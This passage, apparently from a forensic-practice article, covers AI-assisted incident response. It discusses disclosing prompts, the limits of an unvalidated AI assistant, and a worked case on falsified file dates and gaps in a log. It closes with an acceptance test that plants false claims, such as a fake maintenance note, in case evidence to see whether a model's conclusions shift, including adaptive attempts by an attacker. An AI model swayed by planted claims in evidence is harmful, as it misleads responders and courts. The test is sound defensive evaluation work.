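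Barnhart would also disclose the prompt that produced each result. A prompt such as "confirm that this was a backup" might influence a model's answer more than the evidence does. The team should keep the original output as well as the prompt and version, because the same model might answer differently the next time.

### What a live response needs and what a court needs

Barnhart repeats a colleague's comparison between firefighters, who put out a fire and leave, and fire investigators, who work out how it started. According to NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), preparing for incident response should help an organisation reduce the number and impact of incidents. Responders often have to act on incomplete evidence to do this.

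If disconnecting the server costs $10,000 and leaving an active intruder connected costs $500,000 (both invented figures), disconnecting it is worthwhile when the probability of an intruder exceeds 10,000 / 500,000, or 2%. In the earlier example, the missing ticket alone raised that probability to about 17%, which would justify disconnecting the server but would be far too weak to prove in court that an attack took place. The costs also vary, and a hospital might lose much more by disconnecting a server than an office would.

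Responders should prefer actions they can reverse, such as disconnecting a server instead of shutting it down and wiping it, which permanently destroys the contents of its memory. Barnhart similarly cites a rule against using AI for anything that nobody can undo.

The SANS Institute's experimental AI assistant, Protocol SIFT, runs established forensic programs to speed up the first assessment of an incident. The institute says that nobody has validated it for forensic soundness or for use in criminal or civil proceedings. A team can use such a tool to find a lead during an attack, but the team should reproduce the finding with validated methods before presenting it in court.

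Because urgent work can still end up in court, responders should mark early conclusions as provisional and record each action that changed the evidence. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Examination* allows examiners to depart from its recommendations, but tells them to document the circumstances, what they did and the result.

### The finding in the example case

Assume that the remaining checks are now complete. A full backup from 28 May, which the intruder could not alter, does not contain the program. All four of its standard times are in 2021, and nobody was restoring files or installing software when it arrived. The staff who run backups know nothing about the task, and the company's backup storage received no data from it. The router sent its totals to write-once storage every five minutes, and a separate system confirms that the sending address belonged to the server.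 Other servers logged normally that night. The team could then write:

- *Established.* The program's 2021 date is false as a record of when it reached the server, because the program was absent from the protected backup of 28 May. The server's event log has no records from 01:10 to 03:10, although the router recorded traffic from the server during that time. About 41 GB left the network between 01:55 and 02:50.
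- *Probable.* Somebody deliberately concealed the activity. No ordinary file operation that we know of explains the program's dates, the task cites a change ticket that does not exist, and the gap in the log covers both the program's arrival and the transfer. We considered a logging fault that coincided with an undocumented administrative job, but this would not explain the dates. We have not found a command that stopped the logger or a tool that changed the dates.
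- *Open.* We do not know the intruder's final motive or which group was responsible. The contact in the ransom note has not replied, and we cannot identify the files in the transfer. Anyone with access to group A's published malware could have copied the strings in the program.

The team should report the program's arrival time, 01:42:17, separately from the finding that the date is false, and with less certainty, because the arrival time depends on records stored on the server itself.

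The second part gives an opinion about what happened, which managers need when deciding what to do. An expert following Biedermann and Kotsoglou's approach would rephrase it for a court as "These findings are much more probable if somebody concealed the activity than if a logging fault coincided with an undocumented job." The court could then combine that assessment with the other evidence.

### A short acceptance test

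Before relying on a model-assisted process, a team can test whether planted claims change its conclusions:

1. Collect closed cases with known answers, including attacks and harmless activity. Fix the model version, prompts, tools and rules for the whole test.
2. Make two copies of each case. Add one planted claim to the second copy, such as a false maintenance note, without changing the correct answer.
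3. Run the whole process on both copies, including any human review. Reviewers should not see both copies of a case, because the first would reveal the answer to the second.
4. Count *changed conclusions*, where the two copies produce different findings. Separately, count *lost attacks*, which reach an analyst or the final report without the planted claim but not with it.

The team should also run some unaltered cases twice, because models can change their answers by chance. If 3 of 60 such repeats produce different conclusions, 3 changes among 60 pairs with planted claims would not show that the claims had any effect. The team should count false alarms too, since a process that calls everything malicious would never miss an attack.

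Zero changes in 60 independent trials would be encouraging, but it would not show that the true rate is zero. The highest rate *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 4.9%. A single change would raise the limit to about 7.7%. Reducing it to 1% would take 299 trials without a change.

The upper limit on the rate of lost attacks depends only on the number of attack cases. If 30 of the 60 cases are attacks and the process loses none, the true rate could still be as high as about 9.5%. Running six cases ten times each does not produce 60 independent trials, because the repeats share the same evidence and probably many of the same errors.

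A perfect score also doesn't show whether the model would resist an attacker who adapts. In Canale's triage test, repeated attempts with feedback more than doubled the attacker's success rate against the smaller model. The team should therefore also run a test in which someone revises each planted claim after seeing the verdict, and report that result separately.
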